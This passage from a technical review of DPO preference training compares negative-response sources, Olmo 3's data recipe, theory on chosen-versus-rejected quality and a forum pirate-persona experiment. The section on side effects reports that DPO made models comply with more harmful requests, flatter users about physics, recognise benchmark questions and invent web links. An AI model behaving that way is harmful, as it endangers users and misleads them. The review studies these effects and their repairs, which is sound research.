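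Hugging Face used this pair of models before Ai2 did, for SmolLM3, a 3B model with a thinking mode released earlier in 2025. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists a preference dataset for SmolLM3 that combines Tülu 3's prompts with responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Hugging Face trained the model on this dataset with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a relative of DPO that also controls whether the probability of each response rises or falls. SmolLM3 did not then go through reinforcement learning, which was the stage that restored Olmo 3's instruction following.

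### Changing only the rejected response

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 first tried to update the pool of judged responses by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer, better models to write the responses. This gave no improvement over the old OLMo 2 data. Ai2 explains that nearly all the new models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in quality.

They then deliberately made the rejected responses worse by including responses from weak models in every prompt's pool and using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The table shows scores for a development version of the 7B model, with an average over nine benchmarks.

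| Preference data | Average | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New judge and newer models | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models in every pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
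| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Last two combined | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The step from 56.3 to 57.4 is the project's cleanest test of negatives. The chosen response is still the one the judge rated highest, so only the rejected response should change. All nine benchmarks improved, though seven improved by a point or less, and BBH and AlpacaEval 2 account for more than half of the total gain. This is decent evidence that worse negatives help when another model wrote the chosen response. Like Geng and colleagues' experiments, it can't separate the effect of low quality from that of style or likelihood.

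Data from the fixed pair of Qwen models worked about as well as data from the repaired judge pipeline, and it didn't require a judge. The Qwen data was much better for MATH but lowered IFEval by 4.6 points, while the judged data lowered it only slightly. Ai2 calls the two kinds of data complementary and used both. But BBH accounts for about 70% of the improvement from adding the judged data to the Qwen data. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination was only about 1 point better than the Qwen data alone.

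The final Instruct dataset has about 260,000 prompts, including 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations in which the two responses differ only in the last turn. These last turns came from either Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The developers also found that adding more code prompts lowered scores on code, another sign that a prompt's topic doesn't determine what the model learns from its pair of responses.

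### Length

Both methods favoured long answers. In about a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in about a fifth of the Qwen pairs it was more than 564 tokens longer. A model can reduce the DPO loss on such data partly by learning to write more, and the developers found that their models became wordier. They accepted this for Think because longer reasoning tends to help with hard problems. For Instruct, they removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

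This filter lowered scores on AIME and MATH after DPO, but the model with shorter answers was better after reinforcement learning. The developers think it made better use of the 8,000 tokens it could write per answer at that stage.

DPO raised the 7B Instruct model from 6.7 to 23.5 on AIME 2024 and from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH, far more than it raised Think. Some of that gain could come from longer solutions, because the length filter didn't cover mathematics pairs, and particularly since Ai2 had started the Instruct model from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already learned to reason at length. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B Instruct model's score fell from 20.0 to 18.8, while the 32B model's rose from 35.4 to 49.6.

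### Side effects of the preference data

Because Ai2 published Dolci, the data used for Olmo 3's post-training, outsiders could look for things it might teach a model unintentionally. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They measured which groups of features were more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would strengthen those groups.

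When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Dolci with DPO, differences in the data predicted about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed in the model's answers. The test used prompts from Dolci, so this figure may overstate how well the method works on new prompts. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were weaker, at 58%. DPO on these pairs thus seems to teach whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including bold text, tables and emoji.

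Bhalla and colleagues found that it also made two Olmo and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, comply with more harmful requests. In its own account of the work, Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the change to pairs in which the chosen response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Some of these requests presented dangerous instructions as part of a story.

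The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is usually an improvement. Ai2's overall safety score for the 7B Instruct model barely changed during DPO (89.5 to 89.9), possibly because gains on harmless requests offset losses on harmful ones. The 32B model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

Dolci's unjudged pairs train the model to comply whenever Qwen3 0.6B declines a prompt and Qwen3 32B answers it. But Dolci also contains judged pairs, and the results cover the whole mixture, so they don't isolate the effect of the weak negatives. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a similar problem to DPO in OLMo 2, whose rejected responses came from a judged pool of 20 models. Tülu 3's original preference data also made that model easier to jailbreak. The problem therefore doesn't require a fixed pair of models, although such a pair may make it worse.

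Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. The most reliable was reward shaping, which replaces the reward $r$ implied by the DPO loss with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The model then gains nothing from expressing that concept. Reversing the sign rewards a concept instead, which can make a model refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO. Filtering out bad pairs can only stop the model from learning the behaviour. Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy.

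Another repair, activation steering, adds a direction associated with refusal to the model's internal activations during training. Steering on the chosen responses worked poorly and left the model less sensitive to that direction afterwards. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Bhalla and colleagues reason that the model learns to stop refusing from the rejected refusals. If the added direction already accounts for the refusal, the weights need to change less. This fits the view that much of what the model learns here comes from the negatives.

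DPO had some very specific side effects, such as making the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Removing the matching examples from the preference data did not fully stop the increase. Bhalla and colleagues found many more such stories in the SFT data, and suggest that DPO on related examples strengthened a tendency the model already had. The same seems to apply to flattering replies about physics and to recognising which benchmark a question comes from. The researchers' best fixes reduced these behaviours on average, but the only statistically reliable improvement was in a fourth behaviour, inventing web links on sensitive topics.

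### DPO in 2026

Few leading recipes now include DPO of any kind. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, review the published recipes. Timbers dates the move away from DPO to the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage. Most developers now include preferences in the rewards for that stage, and Olmo 3 is the main exception the two discuss. Companies that keep their recipes private may still use DPO.

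The newer pattern is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced it, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to more than ten teachers. The developers train a specialist for each area, such as mathematics or code. A general student then writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. If the student picks a token that it gave a probability of 0.3 and the specialist gave 0.01, that token adds about 3.4 nats to the loss. This training corrects the student's own mistakes, whereas off-policy negatives show it another model's mistakes. Two other new models, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, rely on reinforcement learning without this kind of distillation.

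Lambert suspects that DPO helped Olmo 3 because its SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which write in a very different style from Olmo's base model. Imitating that style leaves flaws that DPO can fix, and developers who generate SFT data with their own models have fewer of them. He still expects DPO to be an easy source of gains for teams starting a new recipe. Timbers thinks the move away from preference training is partly fashion, since few teams have published thorough comparisons.

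None of these teams appears to have reported how probable the rejected responses were under its own model. Ai2 describes the responses by author, benchmark score and length. DPO training already computes this probability, because the loss requires the reference model's log-probability for every rejected response.

Traces from Qwen3 0.6B may be much less improbable for Olmo 3 Think than their source suggests. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, wrote most of the reasoning traces in Olmo's SFT data, so a trace from Qwen3 0.6B may be clumsy and wrong but still in a style that Olmo had already learned to imitate.

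## Are another model's responses better negatives than the model's own?

All of Olmo 3 Think's negatives came from another model, while much of the earlier research on preference training recommended on-policy negatives, which come from the model being trained. The argument for on-policy negatives is that a model's own bad answers contain the errors it makes, so lowering their probability should make those errors rarer. Another model's bad answers may contain errors that the model being trained never makes.

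*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model assigned higher probability to its own responses. But DPO's gradient doesn't shrink when a response is unlikely, so the off-policy responses aren't worse negatives just because of their lower probability.

### Fresh samples and the negative gradient

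Training methods often combine sampling new responses from the current model with a negative gradient, which pushes the model away from bad responses. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues separated these two features. REINFORCE has both, standard DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses has neither.

Their simplest experiment was a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. One reward function peaked at responses that the starting model rarely produced, and the other peaked close to the model's most likely responses. The researchers then trained language models with artificial rewards for length, which favored either the shortest possible response or one close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens. In a harder version of the shortest-response task, most of the preference data consisted of very short responses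 that the starting model seldom wrote.

To test on-policy sampling, they fixed the number of responses in each update and varied how many the model generated at a time. With larger batches, the later updates used responses from an older version of the model. When the goal was short responses, the model reached it sooner with fresher samples, most of all with the skewed data, but freshness made little difference when the goal was average length.

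Tests of the negative gradient compared methods on the same fixed data. DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred responses when the goal was far from the model's usual behaviour, and did about equally well when it was close. In the toy problem, adding a penalty on dispreferred responses to a method that otherwise only imitated good ones closed the gap to IPO, which is good evidence that the penalty itself helped. DPO also beat SFT on real preference data, with Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B.

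Combining the two features worked best. For each prompt, the current model wrote several responses, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the current model to prefer a higher-ranked response to a lower-ranked one. This on-policy DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO on both short-response tasks.

Part of their explanation is a condition on the gradients of the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big] \le 0$$

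If the two gradients point in opposing directions on average, lowering the probability of the rejected response also raises that of the chosen one. If they point in similar directions, the chosen response's probability falls too, which is likelihood displacement. Both log-probabilities fell in the Pythia run. The chosen log-probability rose in the Mistral run, where a pair might consist of a GPT-4 response and a GPT-3.5 one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the greater contrast within the pairs, although the model and the dataset changed too. If they are right, this favours off-policy negatives, because two samples from one model probably resemble each other more than responses from two different models do.

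They also describe something much like the squeezing effect, but call it mode-seeking and consider it an advantage. It helps only if the likely responses are good.

None of these experiments kept the chosen responses fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. They show that fresh pairs help and that negatives help, but they don't show that a negative must be on-policy to be useful.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

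In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the value of fresh pairs at a larger scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated them. In offline training, the copy stayed as it was before DPO, while in fully online training they updated it after every step.

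They trained separate models for mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table includes two tests of chat responses, AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o. NuminaMath is a set of mathematics problems.

| Update of the generating model | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
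|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Fresh responses clearly improved results on all four tests. In mathematics, responses from a model up to 100 steps old worked as well as those from the current one, but in chat, updating the generating model only every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that the AlpacaEval gains may partly reflect the reward model's bias toward long responses.

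The offline pairs in this experiment are off-policy only in the strict sense that Llama generated them before DPO began to change it. At the start of training, they were about as likely as any of its other responses. The experiment therefore shows that a model benefits from training on its newest errors, but it gives no information about negatives from a weaker model.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), a paper on a DPO variant that gives early tokens more weight, reports that its method and all the baselines did better with on-policy than with off-policy data. The comparison changed the preferred response in each pair as well as the negative one. The reward model that ranked the on-policy responses also tended to rank longer ones higher, and longer responses tend to win more comparisons in standard evaluations.

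### Penalising the model's most likely response

If probable negatives are the useful ones, the most useful of all might be the response the model is most inclined to give. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, tests a version of this idea. The reference model answers each prompt by greedy decoding, and training penalises that answer in addition to the usual pair:

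$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\ \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big) \cdot P(y_g)$$

Here $y_g$ is the greedy answer, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $P$ grows with the answer's average log-probability per token. The middle factor is zero unless the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Training treats this factor as a constant.

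The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. AlphaDPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts the target margin for each pair.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 66.9 |
| SimPO | 44.0 | 73.1 |
| AlphaDPO | 41.5 | 74.9 |
| With the penalty on the greedy answer | 46.4 | 78.2 |

The gains over the best baseline are 2.3 points (5.3%) for Llama and 3.3 points (4.4%) for Gemma. This is modest evidence, because AlpacaEval 2 is the only benchmark and Sun also used it to choose the settings. The five best settings for Llama scored between 43.5 and 46.4, with the lowest slightly below SimPO. One alternative form of the penalty did worse than plain DPO. The gate compares whole-response probabilities, so it tends to open when the chosen response is simply the longer one.

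A model's greedy answer isn't necessarily bad. In their own-response experiment, Geng and colleagues used the student's greedy answers as the chosen responses, and that also seemed to help slightly. The method adds a third response and keeps the original rejected one, so it doesn't show that a model's own response is a better negative than the original.

### The model's own responses need selecting

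In the experiments of Tajwar and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues, a reward model or an answer checker decided which of the model's responses to reject. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, use a fixed set of good chosen responses and reject whatever the current model produces, without this selection. They prove that DPO then nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen responses.

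The main step is short. At the start of training every pair has a loss weight of one half, so the average push from the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. In the four-token example, the model samples A 70% of the time, and penalising it lowers A's logit by 0.30. The other 30% of the time it samples another token, and penalising that one raises A's logit by 0.70. The two effects cancel exactly. As long as the margins stay small, the loss weight varies only a little, and what remains is

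$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \Big( -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The second keeps the policy close to the reference model, and the negatives contribute only to this term.

So a model can learn what to avoid from its own responses only if something picks out the bad ones. Responses from a much weaker model don't need to be judged first, because they come from a different distribution and their average gradient isn't zero. Training against them can move the model in a consistent direction, though part of that change may be in style.

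*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a related failure. Taking every chosen response from a strong outside model and every rejected response from the model in training gave worse results than using purely on-policy data. The paper suggests that some of the rejected responses may have been better than the chosen ones. That explanation is odd, since the data excluded pairs in which the rejected response had the higher reward. A simpler possibility is that authorship revealed which response was chosen in every pair, as Curci and colleagues suspect for pairs from a larger and a smaller model.

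### How much the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues mainly argue that the quality of the chosen responses determines how well DPO works, while the quality of the rejected ones matters little. Part of their case is a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, that policy is

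$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

They infer that we shouldn't expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. If beta is 1 and the reference model wrote the negatives, the formula does reduce to $\pi_c$, so the trained model only matches the source of the chosen responses.

With other negatives, the same formula allows the model to go further. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and write the odds of the good answer as its probability divided by that of the bad one. The formula becomes

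$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \times \left( \frac{\text{odds}_c}{\text{odds}_r} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose beta is 1, and both the student and the model behind the chosen responses get the answer right half the time. If the model behind the rejected responses is right 20% of the time, the student ends up at 80%. If that model is also right half the time, the student stays at 50%. This illustrates the delta learning hypothesis, since only the ratio between the two sources matters. A smaller beta makes the effect larger. At 0.1, using chosen responses that are right 60% of the time and the student's own responses as the rejected ones would take the student from 50% to 98%. Real training stops far short of this optimum, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

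Pan and colleagues have a better argument for why the rejected responses may not matter much. Suppose one weak model stops halfway through most of its answers and another repeats itself, while the student and the source of the chosen responses do neither. If the two weak models' remaining answers are alike, DPO has the same optimum whichever model supplies the rejected responses. Beyond some point, how a negative fails, and how badly, makes no difference.

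They also claim that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that isn't in the data, but this third result is less convincing. The proof treats each response as having its own parameter and leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to one. In the four-token example, the probability of A fell from 0.70 to 0.49 although A was neither the chosen nor the rejected token. Taken literally, the theorem would also mean that DPO can't improve a model's responses to new prompts.

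### Changing one side of the pair at a time

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Geng and colleagues also trained in their main experiment. They collected five responses per prompt from several sources and had a reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. About 42,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback and about 4,600 from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations.

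The table averages five benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K, IFEval, the knowledge test MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| SFT | Best | – | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| DPO | Best | The student's current responses | 55.5 | 62.4 |
| DPO | Best | High | 56.1 | 62.0 |
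| DPO | Best | Medium | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| DPO | Best | Low | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO | Best | Worst | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| DPO | High | Worst | 54.9 | 62.5 |
| DPO | Medium | Worst | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| DPO | Low | Worst | 53.5 | 59.8 |

The Open Assistant 2 results support Pan and colleagues' conclusion. Changing the chosen responses moved the average by 3.1 points, compared with 0.5 for changing the rejected ones.

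The UltraFeedback results fit less well with the claim that rejected responses play a minor role. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as the rejected responses get worse, but here the average score rises from 62.0 to 64.3, and the scores on AlpacaEval, IFEval and MMLU rise at every step. Changing the chosen responses had about twice the effect, at 4.5 points, but much of that came from AlpacaEval, where the score went from 25.8 to 36.5. On the other four benchmarks, the average changed by 2.9 points with the chosen responses and by 2.2 with the rejected ones.

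In a second set of experiments, improving the chosen responses helped more than worsening the rejected ones, by a wider margin than in the first. In two comparisons with nearly equal quality gaps, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 and 8.7 points. When the chosen responses stayed the same and only the rejected ones got worse, the score rose by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

The table also directly compares the two sources of negatives, which Pan and colleagues don't discuss. With the same chosen responses, the worst off-policy negatives beat the student's own current responses by 1.1 points on Open Assistant 2 and 1.9 on UltraFeedback. The advantage depends on how bad the off-policy responses are, since highly ranked ones did slightly worse than the student's own on UltraFeedback. The on-policy responses were also unselected, and according to Pan and colleagues' theorem, such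 responses should contribute almost nothing. A fairer comparison would use the student's worst response out of several.

They did use selection when they mixed on-policy data into the best-over-low pairs from UltraFeedback. For 10% of the prompts, the student generated eight responses and the reward model selected the best. If that response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the student's response became the rejected one. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Increasing the share of prompts to 20% brought no further gain. With lower-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval score rose by at most 1.9 points.

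This result shows that a small share of on-policy data can help, particularly when the other data is good. It doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy negatives, because some of the student's responses were chosen. The rejected ones were its best attempts, so training on them is very different from training on its worst mistakes.

### Can this fit with delta learning?

Geng and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Pan and colleagues concluded. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most, and improving the chosen responses soon stopped helping. Both groups trained the same model, so a difference in the model trained can't explain the disagreement.

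The range of quality explains more of it. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best UltraFeedback responses raised the student's average by 7 points, while SFT on Geng and colleagues' weak chosen responses made models worse. Much of DPO's improvement can come from the half of the gradient that pushes toward the chosen response if that response is better than the student's own, but otherwise the improvement has to come from the contrast with something worse. Pan and colleagues' low-over-worst pairs, whose chosen responses ranked fourth out of five, still raised the UltraFeedback average by 5.3 points, more than half of the best gain.

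The choice of benchmarks also contributes. AlpacaEval scores depend strongly on the quality of the chosen responses, and AlpacaEval is one of five benchmarks in Pan and colleagues' study but one of eleven in Geng and colleagues'.

Saturation is a less complete explanation. Pan and colleagues' smallest quality gap may have been past the point where Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off, which would account for the flat results on Open Assistant 2. On UltraFeedback, however, the largest improvement came at the last step, when the rejected responses went from low to worst. The two groups' gaps also can't be compared directly, because one group measured quality with GPT-4o's ratings and the other with a reward model.

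Neither study supports ignoring the rejected responses altogether, and Ai2's gain from deliberately worse negatives in Olmo 3 Instruct points the same way.

### Teaching a character

There is a stronger reason to use the model's own responses as negatives when the aim is to change its manner of speaking rather than to improve its answers. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method for giving an assistant a persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen responses under a system prompt that lists the desired character traits. The developers also start its reasoning with a sentence about expressing those traits. The rejected response is the student's own default response.

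The student's default response is a natural negative because it is the behaviour that the new character has to replace. A weaker model's bland answer shows how another assistant talks without a persona, and lowering its probability might leave the student's own habits nearly intact. Pan and colleagues' formula also supports using the default. With negatives from the reference model and a beta of 1, the optimal model writes like the source of the chosen responses, which is the goal here. Negatives from another source could push the student past that goal, as happened when Geng and colleagues' model turned nearly every word into a heading.

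GLM wrote one response in each pair and the student wrote the other, so the responses still differ in more than character, and the student may also pick up GLM's general style. The training loss combines DPO's contrast between the two responses with an SFT term for the chosen response and a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

An informal experiment from 2026 suggests why those additions may be necessary. It was described in forum comments with few details and no systematic results, so it deserves much less weight than the papers above. One commenter had Llama 8B write both responses in each pair, the chosen one in pirate speech and the rejected one in normal English. Because the same model wrote both, Llama's own quirks should cancel out, leaving pirate speech as the main difference. Yet DPO on these pairs did not generally teach Qwen3-30B-A3B to talk like a pirate.

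The commenter tried several remedies, including longer training at a higher learning rate, but lowering beta worked best. The model then used pirate speech some of the time. It also broke down on both ordinary prompts and mathematics, sometimes repeating the same few punctuation marks, much like the repeated "when" in Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline.

DPO can separate such pairs without changing what the model writes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose "Arr" has a log-probability of −15 as the first word of a response, or about one in three million. At a beta of 0.1, a separation of 50 nats almost removes a pair's gradient. If that separation is spread equally over 100 tokens, each token's log-probability changes by only 0.5 nats, and the probability of "Arr" rises to only about one in two million. At a beta of 0.01, the same reduction in gradient requires 5 nats per token,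 which raises the probability of "Arr" to about one in 22,000. This makes "Arr" more likely to appear, but the log-probabilities have to change ten times as much, which creates more opportunity for damage to the model.

A second commenter reproduced the failure with Qwen3-30B-A3B, using responses written under a pirate system prompt as chosen and normal responses as rejected. The commenter then added to every training and test prompt a sentence asking the model to play a fictional character. With this addition, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B talked like a pirate on about 60% of held-out prompts.

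The commenter's explanation is that DPO brings out a behaviour only if the model recognises it as the difference between the two responses and is already fairly close to showing it. The role-play request would help with the second condition, because it makes pirate speech more likely from the start. That fits the calculation, where a few nats matter far more to a word that begins at one in a hundred than to one that begins at one in three million. But the successful run changed both the prompt and the size of the model, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

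## Which explanations of the effect fit the evidence?

The forum commenter who discussed pirate speech guessed that DPO teaches a model whatever it recognises as the difference between two responses. Researchers have worked out a similar idea more carefully, in which the rejected response matters because DPO subtracts it from the chosen one. On other accounts, negatives mostly sharpen what the model already prefers, only restrain imitation of the chosen response, or matter mainly on unfamiliar prompts. These accounts differ on which negatives should help, so existing results can rule some of them out, at least in their strong forms.

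### Subtracting what both responses share

Suppose a 3B and a 1.5B model from the same family both open with a stock phrase and both mishandle negative numbers, but the 3B model checks its arithmetic more often. SFT on the 3B model's answers teaches all three habits. DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected raises the probability of the two shared habits through the chosen answers and lowers it through the rejected ones. These effects roughly cancel, so DPO mostly teaches the habit of checking.

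Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a perfect classifier has the weight vector $\theta^*$. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle, called the alignment, is 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

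Two teachers label every input, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. With labels of 0 and 1, an input $x$ changes the student's weights in proportion to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Where the teachers agree, the change is zero, even if both are wrong. Averaged over many inputs, the student moves along the difference between the teachers' weight vectors, each scaled to length one. That move initially improves the student if

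$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the alignments of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The part of a classifier's weight vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$ is pure error, and $s$ is the inner product of the student's error with the difference between the teachers' errors. If $s$ is positive, training reinforces mistakes that the student already makes.

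If the teachers have alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.8, their accuracies are about 60%, 53% and 80%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the overlap $s$ must stay below 0.072 / 0.8 = 0.09. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so if all the errors point in random directions, the condition holds about 86% of the time with 100 dimensions and almost always with 1,000. Geng and colleagues give a more conservative bound for a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate: above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

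The improvement can still be tiny. In the example with random errors, accuracy rises by only about 0.1 points even if training stops at the best moment, because most of the difference between the teachers is noise. If training never stops, the student ends up pointing along that difference and its accuracy falls to 55%. The best accuracy is much higher, about 83%, if the teachers make nearly the same mistakes, with errors that differ by a vector of length 0.2 instead of 1.4 and don't overlap with the student's. Cancellation therefore helps more when the two teachers share most of their errors, which is an argument for taking both responses from one model family.

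Some of the evidence fits this account well. The student in the headings experiment overshot, as it would if it moved too far along the difference. Wrong labels should also do limited harm under this account, because the better teacher only has to be right more often on average. The data in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* had many wrong labels. Comparing final answers with the correct ones could order only 18 to 24% of the pairs, and in most of the others both answers were wrong. Among the reasoning pairs that could be ordered, the larger model had the better answer only two thirds of the time, but the student still improved on reasoning.

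The chosen and rejected responses don't seem to need to come from the same model family, though. Lee and colleagues paired rejected solutions from s1-3B with chosen ones from either the s1 or the Nemotron family, and gains on science and code kept growing with the capability gap across both families. A capability gap isn't always enough, either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that training a stronger student to prefer ZeroSearch 7B's responses over ZeroSearch 3B's did not improve it.

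### What the theorem leaves out

With only two possible labels, lowering the probability of one raises the other's by the same amount. The squeezing effect cannot occur because there is no third answer for the probability to go to, so the theorem gives no information about very unlikely negatives. The cancellation is also exact because both labels belong to the same input. In a language model, the two responses soon diverge, so a stock phrase in the middle of one has a different context from the same phrase in the other, and the two cancel only partly.

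The assumption of random errors is even more doubtful. Language models learn from overlapping web text, and many undergo SFT on answers from the same few models, so a teacher's errors may well correlate with the student's. The proof also uses a loss without a reference model or a loss weight. Its guaranteed gain grows with the gap between the teachers, whereas the gains Geng and colleagues measured levelled off.

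Subtraction removes only what both responses have. If the larger model uses more headings, that difference remains in the data. Curci and colleagues prove that a difference can remain within separate kinds of prompt even when it averages out over the whole dataset. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use headings half the time, so a check over the whole dataset finds no difference. But a maths answer with headings, or a chat answer without them, is the chosen response 80% of the time, and the model in training can easily tell maths from chat.

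It is harder to tell which part of the difference is useful. Lee and colleagues used a judge model to rate solutions on five aspects of reasoning, such as factual grounding and whether each step follows from the last, then trained only on the pairs with the largest gap in one aspect. Training on as few as 5,000 such pairs matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500, most consistently when they chose pairs by how well each step followed from the last. This supports the idea that the student learns from a gap in quality, although pairs with very different reasoning probably also differ more in style.

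### Concentration on likely answers

Squeezing could also explain the effect, in which case the content of the negative hardly matters. Training against any unlikely response moves probability towards the model's most likely output, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. In the four-token example, a single training step against D changed the ratio of A's probability to B's as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7. A model that already gives the right answer the highest probability but often samples a worse one would then score higher without learning anything new.

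Squeezing alone does not easily explain the results of Geng and colleagues' headings controls. The same model had written all the responses, yet pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, and reversed pairs moved the model the other way. An effect that ignored content would have looked alike in both orders. Their other reversed control, which used the student's own answers as the rejected responses, is less decisive. Reversing those pairs also replaces an unlikely negative with the model's most likely answer, so squeezing alone should also give a different result.

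Greedy decoding provides another check because it always picks the most likely token, which lowering the temperature does not change. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* compares greedily decoded answers after DPO on UltraFeedback with answers from the SFT model that training started from. The DPO answers won 72% of the comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B and 67% for Llama3-8B. If the SFT answers were also decoded greedily, DPO must have changed which tokens were most likely.

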